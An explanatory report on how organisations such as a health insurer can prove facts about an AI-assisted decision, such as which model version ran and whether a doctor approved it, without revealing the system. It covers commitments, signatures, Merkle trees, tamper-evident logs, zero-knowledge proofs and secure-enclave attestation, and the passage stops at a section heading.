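# Proving how a decision was made without revealing the system that made it

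## What is to be proved, to whom, and the basic tools

Banks, insurers, tax offices and police forces use computer systems to make decisions about people, and they often keep those systems secret. The people affected usually have to take the organisation's word for how a decision was made. Researchers in cryptography, computer security and law have developed methods that let an organisation prove particular facts about how it used its system while keeping the system secret.

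The organisation that makes the claims is the prover, and the sceptical outsider who checks them is the verifier. The main methods are tamper-evident logs (records that nobody can alter without detection), secure enclaves (parts of a computer designed to stop even its owner from reading or changing them), zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else), re-running a sample of past decisions, and approvals that a named person signs with a cryptographic key. They differ greatly in cost and in whom the verifier must still trust.

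### Four claims about one refusal

Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment. The patient complains, and the insurer answers with four claims:

1. Version 4.2 of its AI model scored the case.
2. That version had passed an audit.
3. No patient messages went into its training.
4. A licensed doctor approved the refusal.

The patient doubts all four. The insurer will not show her the model, which it regards as a trade secret, and it cannot show her other patients' files for comparison.

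Each of the four claims states a process property, meaning a fact about how the insurer reached the decision rather than whether the decision was right. All four could be true and the refusal still be medically wrong, since an audited model can misjudge a case and a doctor can approve the mistake. The refusal could also be right even if no doctor opened the file. Process properties are still worth proving because they are often what the organisation promised, and because a question such as which model ran has a definite answer even when honest doctors disagree about whether the treatment was necessary.

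A model version here means the exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and everything else that shapes an answer: the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tools and the settings. An insurer that rewrites the system prompt has a new version, even if the weights and the version name stay the same.

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns something very close to the fourth claim. Its plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care, although its policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v.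 UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company's internal AI Review Board assessed it. The company may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim.

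The plaintiffs will have to work out who really decided from memos, training materials and the names of staff. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees are involved in issuing notices of non-coverage. This is roughly how people establish process properties today. It is slow and expensive, and much of the evidence is what the company wrote about itself.

The proof needed also depends on who is asking for it. A court can compel disclosure, and a regulator can inspect a system in confidence. The patient can do neither, and she probably couldn't interpret the model if she had it. A state that wants to check another state's claims about its AI systems has no judge to appeal to. A confidential inspection convinces the patient only as far as she trusts the inspector, but some cryptographic methods produce evidence that anyone with a laptop can check.

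### Why publishing the code does not settle it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor desirable, which counts against the obvious remedy of making the insurer publish everything.

They also argue that reading code is a poor way to find out what a program will do, even for experts. A multibillion-dollar industry exists largely because malicious code is so hard to recognise on inspection. Machine learning makes code even less informative, because the source code contains only the method of learning, while the decision rule comes from the data. Running the program helps, but testers can try only a finite number of inputs, and strictly speaking they learn nothing about the inputs they haven't tried. Some systems also change as they run, so a disclosed rule may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

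These arguments are about understanding a system, so better tools for analysing models could weaken them. Another of their points would hold however good those tools became. People could still wonder whether the organisation used the disclosed rule in their own case. Even if the insurer published every weight of version 4.2 and the patient hired someone who understood them all, she would not know whether version 4.2 had scored her file.

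Disclosure can be undesirable. A tax office that publishes the warning signs it looks for helps tax cheats avoid them. Companies have legitimate trade secrets. The inputs and outputs of decisions are often private data, such as medical records in the insurer's case, which the law may forbid anyone to publish.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York case that shows what can go wrong behind such secrecy. The city's medical examiner developed a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to analyse mixed DNA samples from crime scenes. The examiner obtained regulatory approval, began to use the program in criminal cases in 2011, and refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure. A defence expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data in certain circumstances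 without notifying the user, and argued that someone must have added it after the approval on which the courts had relied. The insurer's second claim has the same weakness, because an audit of version 4.2 does not help the patient if something else scored her case.

Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the examiner had no good reason for secrecy, and that unjustified secrets should be disclosed. A proof about a hidden system is a second-best remedy, for cases where the secret deserves protection. Such proofs should not become an excuse for hiding things that ought to be public.

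### The verification dilemma

Where the secret does deserve protection, the insurer faces what Bamberger and colleagues call a verification dilemma. It must either reveal far more than the fact in question, or reveal nothing and not be believed. The usual legal remedies are confidentiality agreements and court orders that restrict who may see a document. These mostly help after the secret is out. A confidentiality agreement lets its holder claim compensation for a leak, but the people who read the secret still know it.

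The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out European law's own answer. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It asked whether CK had a right to verify what the company told her, since otherwise any company could supply false information and the right of access would be useless.

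The Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation because it is not intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company objects that the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore unlawful.

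This use of a trusted third party is a sensible way out of the dilemma. It settles who may look at the secret, but does much less to settle whether what they are shown is what actually ran. The Vienna court's own expert had proposed that the agency also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated with the same rule, so that she could check whether her own was consistent with them. But that list would contain other people's data, so it too may have to go to the authority or court first. A judge who receives a formula in a sealed file is in much the same position as the patient, because she also needs some reason to believe it is the right formula.

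### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues wanted evidence of exactly that kind, and the property they hoped to secure with it is procedural regularity. A process has it when the decision-maker applies the same procedure to everyone and did not design that procedure to disadvantage a particular person. They break it down into four guarantees:

- The decision-maker used the same policy for every decision.
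- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would concern.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If the process needs random choices, no interested party controls them.

The last guarantee matters for lotteries, such as the US immigrant visa lottery that the paper uses as its worked example, and also for the insurer if its model picks its words or scores partly at random. If the decision-maker controls the random choices, others can't be sure that it didn't choose the outcome itself. The paper's remedy is to derive all the randomness from one short recorded number, called a seed, and to draw that seed from sources the decision-maker can't influence.

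Well before any decision, the insurer publishes a commitment A to its decision policy, here model version 4.2. A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. For each case, the insurer then publishes a commitment B to the inputs and a commitment C to the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the policy behind A, applied to the inputs behind B, gives the outcome behind C. The patient sees none of the three secrets, but she can check that the proof holds and that the same A appears in everybody's case. If the matter goes to court, a judge can order the insurer to open the commitments and can verify that the policy, inputs and outcome it reveals are the ones it committed to.

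This guarantee almost completely settles the patient's first doubt. It also settles the second if the auditor examined the exact version that A fixes. It does not address the third and fourth, because a model is trained before there is any policy to commit to, and a doctor's approval is not a computation. Kroll and colleagues also state explicitly that procedural regularity does not make the policy a good one. With a large neural network, the guarantee is even weaker than it sounds, because running the same weights on every file counts as applying the same policy even if two nearly identical patients get different answers for reasons that nobody can state.

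The insurer also has to publish its commitment before it refuses anyone, because a commitment published after the complaint arrives proves only what the insurer held on that day, not what it held on the day of the refusal. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers must build accountability in from the beginning, since tools they add afterwards are much weaker.

### Hashes and commitments

The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed size, 32 bytes for the widely used function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If the insurer packs the weights, the system prompt and the settings of version 4.2 into one file, 32 bytes identify the whole file. An auditor who wrote down those 32 bytes last year can check whether she has the same file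 today by hashing it and comparing the results.

There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must have the same hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. With a 256-bit hash, a blind search for any two files with the same hash takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need about ten trillion years.

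A hash alone is bad at keeping secrets, however. The outcome of a case might be one of two words, "paid" or "refused", and anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The insurer therefore adds a salt, a string of random bytes that it keeps to itself, and publishes

commitment = hash(salt, data).

To open the commitment later, the insurer hands over the salt and the data, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the published value. The commitment is hiding, which means that nobody can test guesses about the contents without the salt. It is also binding, which means that the insurer cannot find a different salt and different data that produce the published value, so it cannot change "refused" to "paid" afterwards. Kroll and colleagues compare the commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that this envelope needs no guard and anyone can copy it.

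The mathematics doesn't stop the insurer from committing to a false record or to nonsense, or from claiming to have lost the salt when a judge asks for it. If the insurer doesn't produce the salt, everyone can see that it has failed to open its commitment, but not why. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority might then assume the worst about the missing contents, much as courts do when a party destroys evidence. A commitment also needs a reliable date, so they propose publishing it somewhere that provides one, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.

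### Signatures

A commitment fixes what the insurer's record contains, but a digital signature is needed to identify the person behind it. The signer holds two matching keys, a private one she keeps secret and a public one she gives to everybody. She uses the private key to compute a signature over a piece of data, in practice over its hash. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits both the key and the data. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, and altering even one character of the signed record makes the check fail.

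The insurer's case has at least two natural signers. The auditor can sign a statement that contains the hash of version 4.2 and the words "passed on 3 March". The doctor can sign the record of the refusal. Because the auditor's statement includes the hash, the insurer cannot attach it to version 4.3 unnoticed, a protection the New York defendants lacked.

The doctor's signature shows the patient that somebody with access to a certain key signed a certain record. To conclude that a licensed doctor approved it, she also needs someone, such as a medical register, to vouch that the key belongs to a doctor, and she needs to believe that the doctor keeps the key private. Even then, the signature doesn't show whether the doctor read the file before signing.

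### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

An insurer makes many decisions, and publishing a separate commitment for each is clumsy. With a Merkle tree, the insurer can publish a single hash that commits it to the whole list of decisions, then prove to each patient that her entry is on that list.

Suppose the insurer makes eight decisions one morning. It makes a salted commitment to each, which gives eight hashes, h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on, leaving four hashes. Pairing again gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives the root. The insurer publishes only the root. Changing any of the eight entries would change every hash above it, including the root.

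Now suppose the patient's refusal is the third entry. The insurer gives her the record, its salt and three further hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the rest herself:

- her record and its salt give h3
- h3 with h4 gives h34
- h12 with h34 gives h1234
- h1234 with h5678 gives the root

If her result equals the published root, her record was on the list when the insurer published it. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. They reveal nothing about the other seven patients, because the salts hide the records behind the hashes.

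The proof stays small because doubling the list adds only one level to the tree, and therefore one hash to the proof. To check a list of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) decisions, the patient needs a proof of 20 hashes at 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is on a list, not that the entry is true or that the list is complete. It therefore cannot by itself establish the insurer's third claim, "no patient messages", which is about what is absent. The patient also has to know that she is seeing the same root as everyone else, because an insurer that gave each patient a private root could show each of them a different list.

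### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

With the tools so far, the insurer can fix its secrets and later open them, but opening them discloses them. To show that the model behind A turns the file behind B into the score behind C, it would have to hand over the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, remove the need to disclose it. This report explains later how they work, and starts here with the three properties they guarantee.

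Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, even a cheating prover can convince the verifier only with a probability that can be made negligibly small. Zero knowledge means that even a cheating verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Bamberger and colleagues, with Goldwasser among them, illustrate the three properties with a story about a pine tree. A man boasts to a mathematician that he can count the needles on a tree at a glance. She has no way to check a total he gives her, so she pulls off a handful out of his sight and asks how many needles she is holding. If he can count the tree, he subtracts the new total from the old one and is right every time, which is completeness. If he is bluffing, he has to guess. With a handful equally likely to be any number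 from 1 to 100, he has a one in a hundred chance of guessing right, and a one in ten billion chance of doing so five times in a row. This is soundness, and the mathematician can make his chance as small as she likes by asking for more rounds. He tells her only the number of needles in her hand, which she could have counted herself, so she never learns how many are on the tree.

That last observation is close to the formal definition. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything she saw by herself, knowing only that the statement is true. Seeing it therefore cannot have taught her anything about the secret.

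Under this definition, a proof reveals only that the statement is true. If the insurer proves that the patient's score fell below the threshold for payment, the patient learns that it did. The insurer and the verifier therefore have to choose the statement with care and put it in a form that a computer can check. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to prove its secret software is novel. A program cannot test for novelty, so the parties must first agree on a measurable stand-in, such as a low similarity to a list of known programs. The insurer's fourth claim, that a doctor considered the case, needs the same treatment because no program can test it directly. A program can test whether the refusal carries a valid signature from a key on the medical register, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that it does without revealing which doctor signed.

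## Logs that show any later change

A Merkle root commits to a finished list, but an insurer adds new decisions to its list every day. A patient may dispute a refusal years after the insurer recorded it, and she needs to know that nobody has edited the entry since. A tamper-evident log lets her check this even as the list grows.

### Hash chains

The simplest version is a hash chain. Whenever the insurer adds an entry, it computes a new value, called the head, from the previous head and the new entry:

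new head = hash(previous head, new entry).

Each head therefore depends on every entry before it. Suppose the insurer's third entry records that model version 4.3 scored the patient's case, and the insurer later changes this to 4.2. The third head changes, and so does every later head. Anyone who wrote down one of those heads before the edit can see that it no longer matches the log.

The chain can show a later change only if someone outside the insurer has a copy of a head. Otherwise, the insurer can alter the third entry and recompute every head from there onwards in moments.

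Hash chains are also slow to check. If each entry is a 32-byte commitment and a million entries follow the patient's, the insurer has to send her all 32 megabytes of them to connect her entry to the latest head. A Merkle tree needs only a few hundred bytes to do this, so large logs use trees.

### A tree that grows

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a log of this kind for the web. The operator hashes each new entry, adds it at the right-hand end of the tree and recomputes the hashes above it, up to the root. It then signs a statement of the new root, the number of entries and the time. If the operator signs two roots that can't belong to the same growing log, anyone who holds both signed statements can show them to a court as proof that it cheated.

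To check that today's log extends yesterday's, the patient asks for a consistency proof. Say yesterday's log had three entries and today's has seven. Yesterday's root was the hash of h12 and h3, where h12 covers the first two entries. The operator sends her four hashes: h3, h4, h12 and h567, the last of which covers entries five to seven. She then computes:

- h12 with h3 gives yesterday's root
- h3 with h4 gives h34
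- h12 with h34 gives h1234
- h1234 with h567 gives today's root

She used the same h12 and h3 to reach both roots, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If the operator had altered one of them, no set of hashes would lead to both roots. The proof has at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### Split views and witnesses

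A consistency proof connects two roots that one person holds, so it doesn't guarantee that everyone is checking the same log. An operator with the signing key can keep two versions and show them to different people. The patient might see a log in which a doctor approved her refusal, while the regulator sees one with no refusal. Both versions only add entries, so both pass every test. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't prevent this, which is called a split view, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

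The patient and the regulator would discover the trick if they compared roots, because no consistency proof can link the two versions. Patients and regulators don't normally do this, so newer designs use witnesses, which are independent organisations that remember the last root they signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, a witness requires a consistency proof from the old one, checks it and adds its own signature. It doesn't need to read the entries. The patient's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have co-signed it.

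The number of witnesses an operator must corrupt to get two conflicting roots accepted depends on how many signatures the software requires. If it requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, the operator needs *k* witnesses to sign each root, and the two groups share at least 2*k* − *n* members. An honest witness never signs both roots, so every shared member must be corrupt. With five witnesses, the operator must corrupt three if the software requires four signatures, and one if it requires three. If it requires only two, the operator needs no corrupt witnesses, because it can show each root to a different pair of honest ones.

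The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent. Five witnesses that the insurer pays, or that all run on the same cloud provider's machines, may provide no more assurance than one.

### The web's experience

Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specified, has the longest record. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate that links the site's name to its public key. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder with access to the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, and Google had no public list in which it could have spotted them.

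Certificate authorities now submit certificates to public logs, which return a signed timestamp as a promise to include them. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Anyone with a timestamp can later ask for proof that the certificate was included, and failure to supply it is evidence of misconduct by the log's operator. The logs make bad certificates hard to hide, though they don't directly prevent authorities from issuing them. In 2015 Google caught Symantec, a certificate authority, issuing certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec first reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec eventually admitted to over 2,600.

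In 2018, Chrome and Safari began rejecting new certificates that lacked log timestamps, and Firefox followed in 2025. Chrome has also required authorities to log every certificate since 15 June 2026, according to *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a blog post by the certificate seller Certera. Browsers deal with split views rather crudely, by requiring timestamps from logs run by at least two organisations.

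Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* describes operators' constant trouble with databases and storage, in logs that often hold more than two billion certificates each. Five organisations log most of the world's certificates. Operators are now moving to a cheaper design, the static log, which publishes the tree as plain files that any web server can store and copy. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down three months later. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists two static logs, Sycamore and Willow, as its production logs. Chrome's rules required each certificate to appear in at least one log of the older type, but DeBlasio (2025) wrote in *Discussion* that Chrome's team was increasingly comfortable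 dropping this requirement.

Even a very large insurer makes far fewer decisions than there are certificates issued for websites, so the number of log entries is unlikely to be an obstacle.

### Logs for software and AI models

Software publishers have adopted the web's log design. With Sigstore, an open-source project, a developer can sign a program without guarding a key for years. She logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that account. She signs the program's hash, discards the key and records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Users later check that she signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore released a second version of Rekor, also built from static files, in October 2025.

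The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, does the same for AI models. It hashes every file that makes up a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. If the insurer bought version 4.2 from a vendor, it could prove that its files are the ones the vendor signed. But if the insurer leaves its system prompt and settings out of the signed folder, it can still change them without invalidating the signature. The signature also doesn't prove that anyone ran the signed files on the patient's case.

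The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more general scheme called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In June 2026 it published the design as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as an audit report, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules, then appends the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. A web log's timestamp is only its operator's promise to add an entry later, whereas a SCITT service must register the statement before it releases the receipt.

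Birkholz and colleagues require a service's log to be append-only and to show everyone the same sequence, but they let each service decide how. The log can hold hashes of sensitive statements instead of the statements themselves, but the order and timing of the entries may still reveal information.

The standard covers software supply chains, and there is no agreed format yet for decisions about people. In late November 2026 the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* document list had one finished standard, two drafts in the last stages of approval and one working group draft at an earlier stage. It also had 39 related documents, many about AI agents and their decisions. These are individual proposals, which anybody can submit, and the IETF has endorsed none of them.

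### Sealed orders and secret rules

The most developed design for logging secret decisions about people comes from surveillance. When US police want a user's data from a technology company, they often need a court order. Courts seal many of these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. The seals should be temporary, but courts forget to lift them. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows these figures only because Google chose to publish them.

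Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, proposed a public append-only ledger to which all three parties post:

- The judge posts a commitment to each order, with the date on which its seal expires.
- The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order allowed.

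The public can see that the orders exist and check the proofs without being able to read any of the orders, and it can demand the documents when the seals expire. The design also makes some forgeries much harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to keep a wiretap running for about a year. Under the proposed system, a company that received an order would look for a matching commitment on the ledger before handing anything over.

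A proof that identifies the court order it relies on may reveal too much, such as which judge signed it. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of the last thousand orders, without showing which one.

The courts would also publish joint statistics without pooling their files. Each judge splits a number, such as her count of orders against Google, into twelve random-looking pieces and sends one to each of the twelve federal circuit courts of appeals, which compute the national total from the pieces. As long as one of the twelve courts stays honest, nobody learns any single judge's figure.

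Frankle and colleagues built prototypes in which each proof took up 287 bytes, plus the commitments it referred to. Creating a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. Checking one took a few milliseconds for a match with a named order and about a third of a second for a match with one of a thousand orders. The twelve courts' part of a sum over 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders took far longer, up to tens of minutes. The tests used random data, with one computer simulating all the judges, but they suggest that the amount of computing needed wouldn't stop a court system from doing this.

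The set-up still requires some trust. The proofs depend on keys generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several reputable institutions, such as the Supreme Court, generate the keys jointly, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its share of the secret numbers.

Sometimes both the rule and the case are secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposed a record-keeping system for secret laws, including secret rules on when agencies may read encrypted data. Agencies post commitments to their records and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records obey the rules, without revealing either to the public. The system stops anyone from back-dating a record and could run on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together.

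An insurer could use the same method for confidential medical guidelines, which the court in the UnitedHealth case allowed the company to withhold. That would do little to reassure a patient, because the insurer could follow its guidelines even if they allowed it to refuse every claim.

 

### False entries and missing entries

A log of this kind proves that an entry has not changed since someone wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that every decision has an entry.

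If the insurer logs "version 4.2" when version 4.3 scored the case, the log preserves the false entry. Birkholz and colleagues accept that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. Logging still makes lying harder, because the insurer has to choose its story before it knows which refusals people will challenge, and it can't revise that story if an employee's email later contradicts it.

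Missing entries are the worse problem because they leave no record for other evidence to contradict. Frankle and colleagues state that technology alone can't make a log match events in the world. Their ledger gives the police and the company reasons to report each other, but the two could collude and post nothing.

A first remedy is to number the entries, so that a missing number shows that someone has removed one. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* proposes records of AI agents' actions that carry consecutive numbers and form a hash chain. *VTL* (2026) numbers whole segments of a log and ties each segment to an outside timestamp. Numbering does not reveal a decision that never received a number.

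Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, improves on this for AI systems that refuse to generate harmful content. The system logs each request before it evaluates it, and logs the outcome afterwards. Applied to the insurer, every claim would get an entry on arrival, and the totals would have to satisfy

claims received = claims paid + claims refused + processing errors.

A claim with no outcome is then easy to notice. But the equation still balances if the insurer leaves out both the claim and its outcome, and Kamimura acknowledges that unlogged requests go undetected.

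Finding missing entries requires a count from outside the log. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another individual IETF proposal, calls for a second account of activity from a different party. Hospitals could provide one here. If they sent the insurer 10,000 claims in March and the log shows 9,940, 60 are missing. This works only if the two counts are independent, and a later version of *Disclosure Evidence* warns that one company often runs both systems and can suppress the second count too.

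People affected by the decisions can help check that the log is complete. If an insurer includes a signed receipt with every refusal letter, each patient can check that her case is in the log, and she has evidence if the entry later disappears. This can work even if few patients check. If 2% of them do and the insurer leaves out 200 refusals at random, the chance that none of those 200 patients notices is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or just under 2%. The insurer is much less likely to be caught if it chooses its omissions carefully, for instance by leaving out patients who are too ill to complain. The method fails for sealed surveillance orders, because the target doesn't know there is anything to check.

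The strongest remedy is a rule that a decision without a receipt is void. Birkholz and colleagues advise users not to accept statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust, and Frankle and colleagues want judges to check the ledger before admitting surveillance data as evidence. The web's certificate logs work for the same reason. A certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, and they require a timestamp from a log, so an authority that skips the log mostly harms its own customers.

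A refusal to pay is different because the insurer can keep its money without anyone's cooperation. For the rule to have any force here, insurance law would have to change so that a claim counts as approved unless the insurer issues a refusal with a receipt within, say, 30 days. An insurer that left a refusal out of the log would then have to pay the claim. This change wouldn't prevent false entries, since a refusal with a receipt could still name the wrong model.

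### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 12 gives a detailed list of what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

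None of these articles requires tamper-evident logs, so an ordinary database that the company can edit seems to satisfy them. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system, but the patient is worried about the insurer itself. The Act also gives authorities, but not the patient, access to the logs on request.

These duties may not even cover her case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on healthcare benefits. A private insurer's refusal of a single claim doesn't clearly fall under either.

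The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 will probably move the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

### How signatures age

Medical disputes can last for many years, much longer than six months, and signatures become less reliable as evidence over such periods. An RSA public key, one of the most common kinds, contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key and sign documents with any date they like. A genuine old signature is then no longer good evidence, because nobody can tell it from a new forgery.

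In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number of this kind, the largest publicly factored at the time. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record reached 896 bits in September 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude. Standards bodies had already phased out the once-common 1024-bit keys as too weak. The 2048-bit keys in common use today are far harder to break, but that is not enough for a signature that a court must be able to rely on in 2050.

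The usual answer is re-timestamping. Suppose the doctor signs the refusal in 2026. In 2035, while her type of key is still safe, an archive hashes the record together with her signature and the certificate for her key. A timestamping service then signs that hash and the date with a stronger algorithm. If someone breaks the doctor's key in 2040, the patient can still show that the signature existed in 2035, when nobody could have forged it. The archive has to repeat this before each new algorithm weakens, because a timestamp added after a break is useless. One timestamp can cover a million records if the archive puts them in a Merkle tree and timestamps the root.

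Hash functions also weaken over time, though more slowly. When one does, the archive has to hash the original records again with a new function, because a fresh timestamp on an old hash protects only the old hash. *Polymorphic Merkle Logs* (DeHerrera and Collier, 2026) describes how awkward this is for a log in daily use, whose operator can start a separate log, keep relying on the weaker function, or rehash every entry. The paper proposes a log that supports several hash functions over the same tree.

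A well-kept log also helps old signatures remain credible. If a newspaper printed the log's root in 2026, an inclusion proof shows that the doctor's signature existed by then. This evidence depends on the hash function and the newspaper, so it holds even if every RSA key from that year is later broken.

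## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

The insurer writes its own log entries, so it can record "version 4.2" when version 4.3 scored the case, and the log will preserve the false entry. The patient would have better evidence if the computer that ran the model produced the record and the insurer couldn't interfere with that computer. Chipmakers sell hardware designed for this. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded into the enclave. The attestation can convince people who have no physical access to the machine.

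Most customers use enclaves for privacy. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the party that secures it, such as Intel, and the party that controls the data. The patient cares more about integrity, meaning that the insurer, which runs the chip, didn't change the computation.

Intel's older enclave design, SGX, isolates a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a software computer with its own operating system), which leaves much more room for a large model.

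### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the insurer runs version 4.2 in a TDX enclave. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that attests to what large language models do on this hardware. An attestation goes roughly as follows:

1. The processor holds secret keys that the insurer's software can't read. Intel issues a certificate that links the machine's signing key to a genuine Intel processor.
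2. When the machine creates the enclave, Intel's firmware hashes the software that goes into it. This hash is the measurement. The processor also records a measurement of the firmware.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. Without it, the insurer could send her an old report from a day when the right software was running.
4. The software in the enclave does its work, then gives the processor the random number and the hashes of whatever it wants to attest to. The processor combines these with the measurements and seals them with a secret key. A small enclave written by Intel checks the seal and signs the report. It has to check because the insurer's untrusted software carries the report from one to the other.
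5. The verifier checks the signature and Intel's certificate, looks for her random number, and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

A genuine report could still come from a different machine than the one that answers the verifier. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to include the enclave's connection key in the report. The verifier then knows that her encrypted connection ends inside the enclave she has checked.

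The patient isn't present when the insurer scores her file, so she can't send a random number. Chantasantitam and colleagues let another party request the report and pass it to any number of verifiers. The hospital could do this by attaching a random number to each claim. If the insurer chose the number itself, the report would show what the enclave computed, but the patient would need a log entry or timestamp to know when the computation happened.

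### Binding the model, the file and the answer

So far, the report identifies a piece of software and contains nothing about the patient. The link to her case goes into a small field that the software in the enclave can fill. In simplified form, the insurer's software would put this there:

field = hash(random number, hash(weights), hash(system prompt), hash(patient's file), hash(score)).

The patient has her own file and score, so the insurer gives her the remaining values and she recomputes the field. If the result matches the signed report, she has evidence that these weights turned her file into this score. The hashes of the file and the score need salts, as commitments do.

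Recent designs differ mainly in what they include. *KNOX* (2026) binds the hashes of the weights, the input and the output to an attestation from the GPU, the chip that does most of a large model's arithmetic. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt, which matters because changing the prompt creates a new model version. Settings and tools should be included for the same reason, unless the measured software already contains them.

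This kind of report proves a computation, but the insurer could still misuse it. The insurer could feed the enclave an altered file, though the patient would notice if she checked the hash against her own copy. It could also ignore the score and decide some other way. If the model uses randomness, the insurer could run the file ten times, each with a genuine report, and keep the one run that supports a refusal. To prevent this, the measured software has to take its randomness from a seed that the insurer can't choose, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for lotteries.

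### Extending the enclave to a GPU

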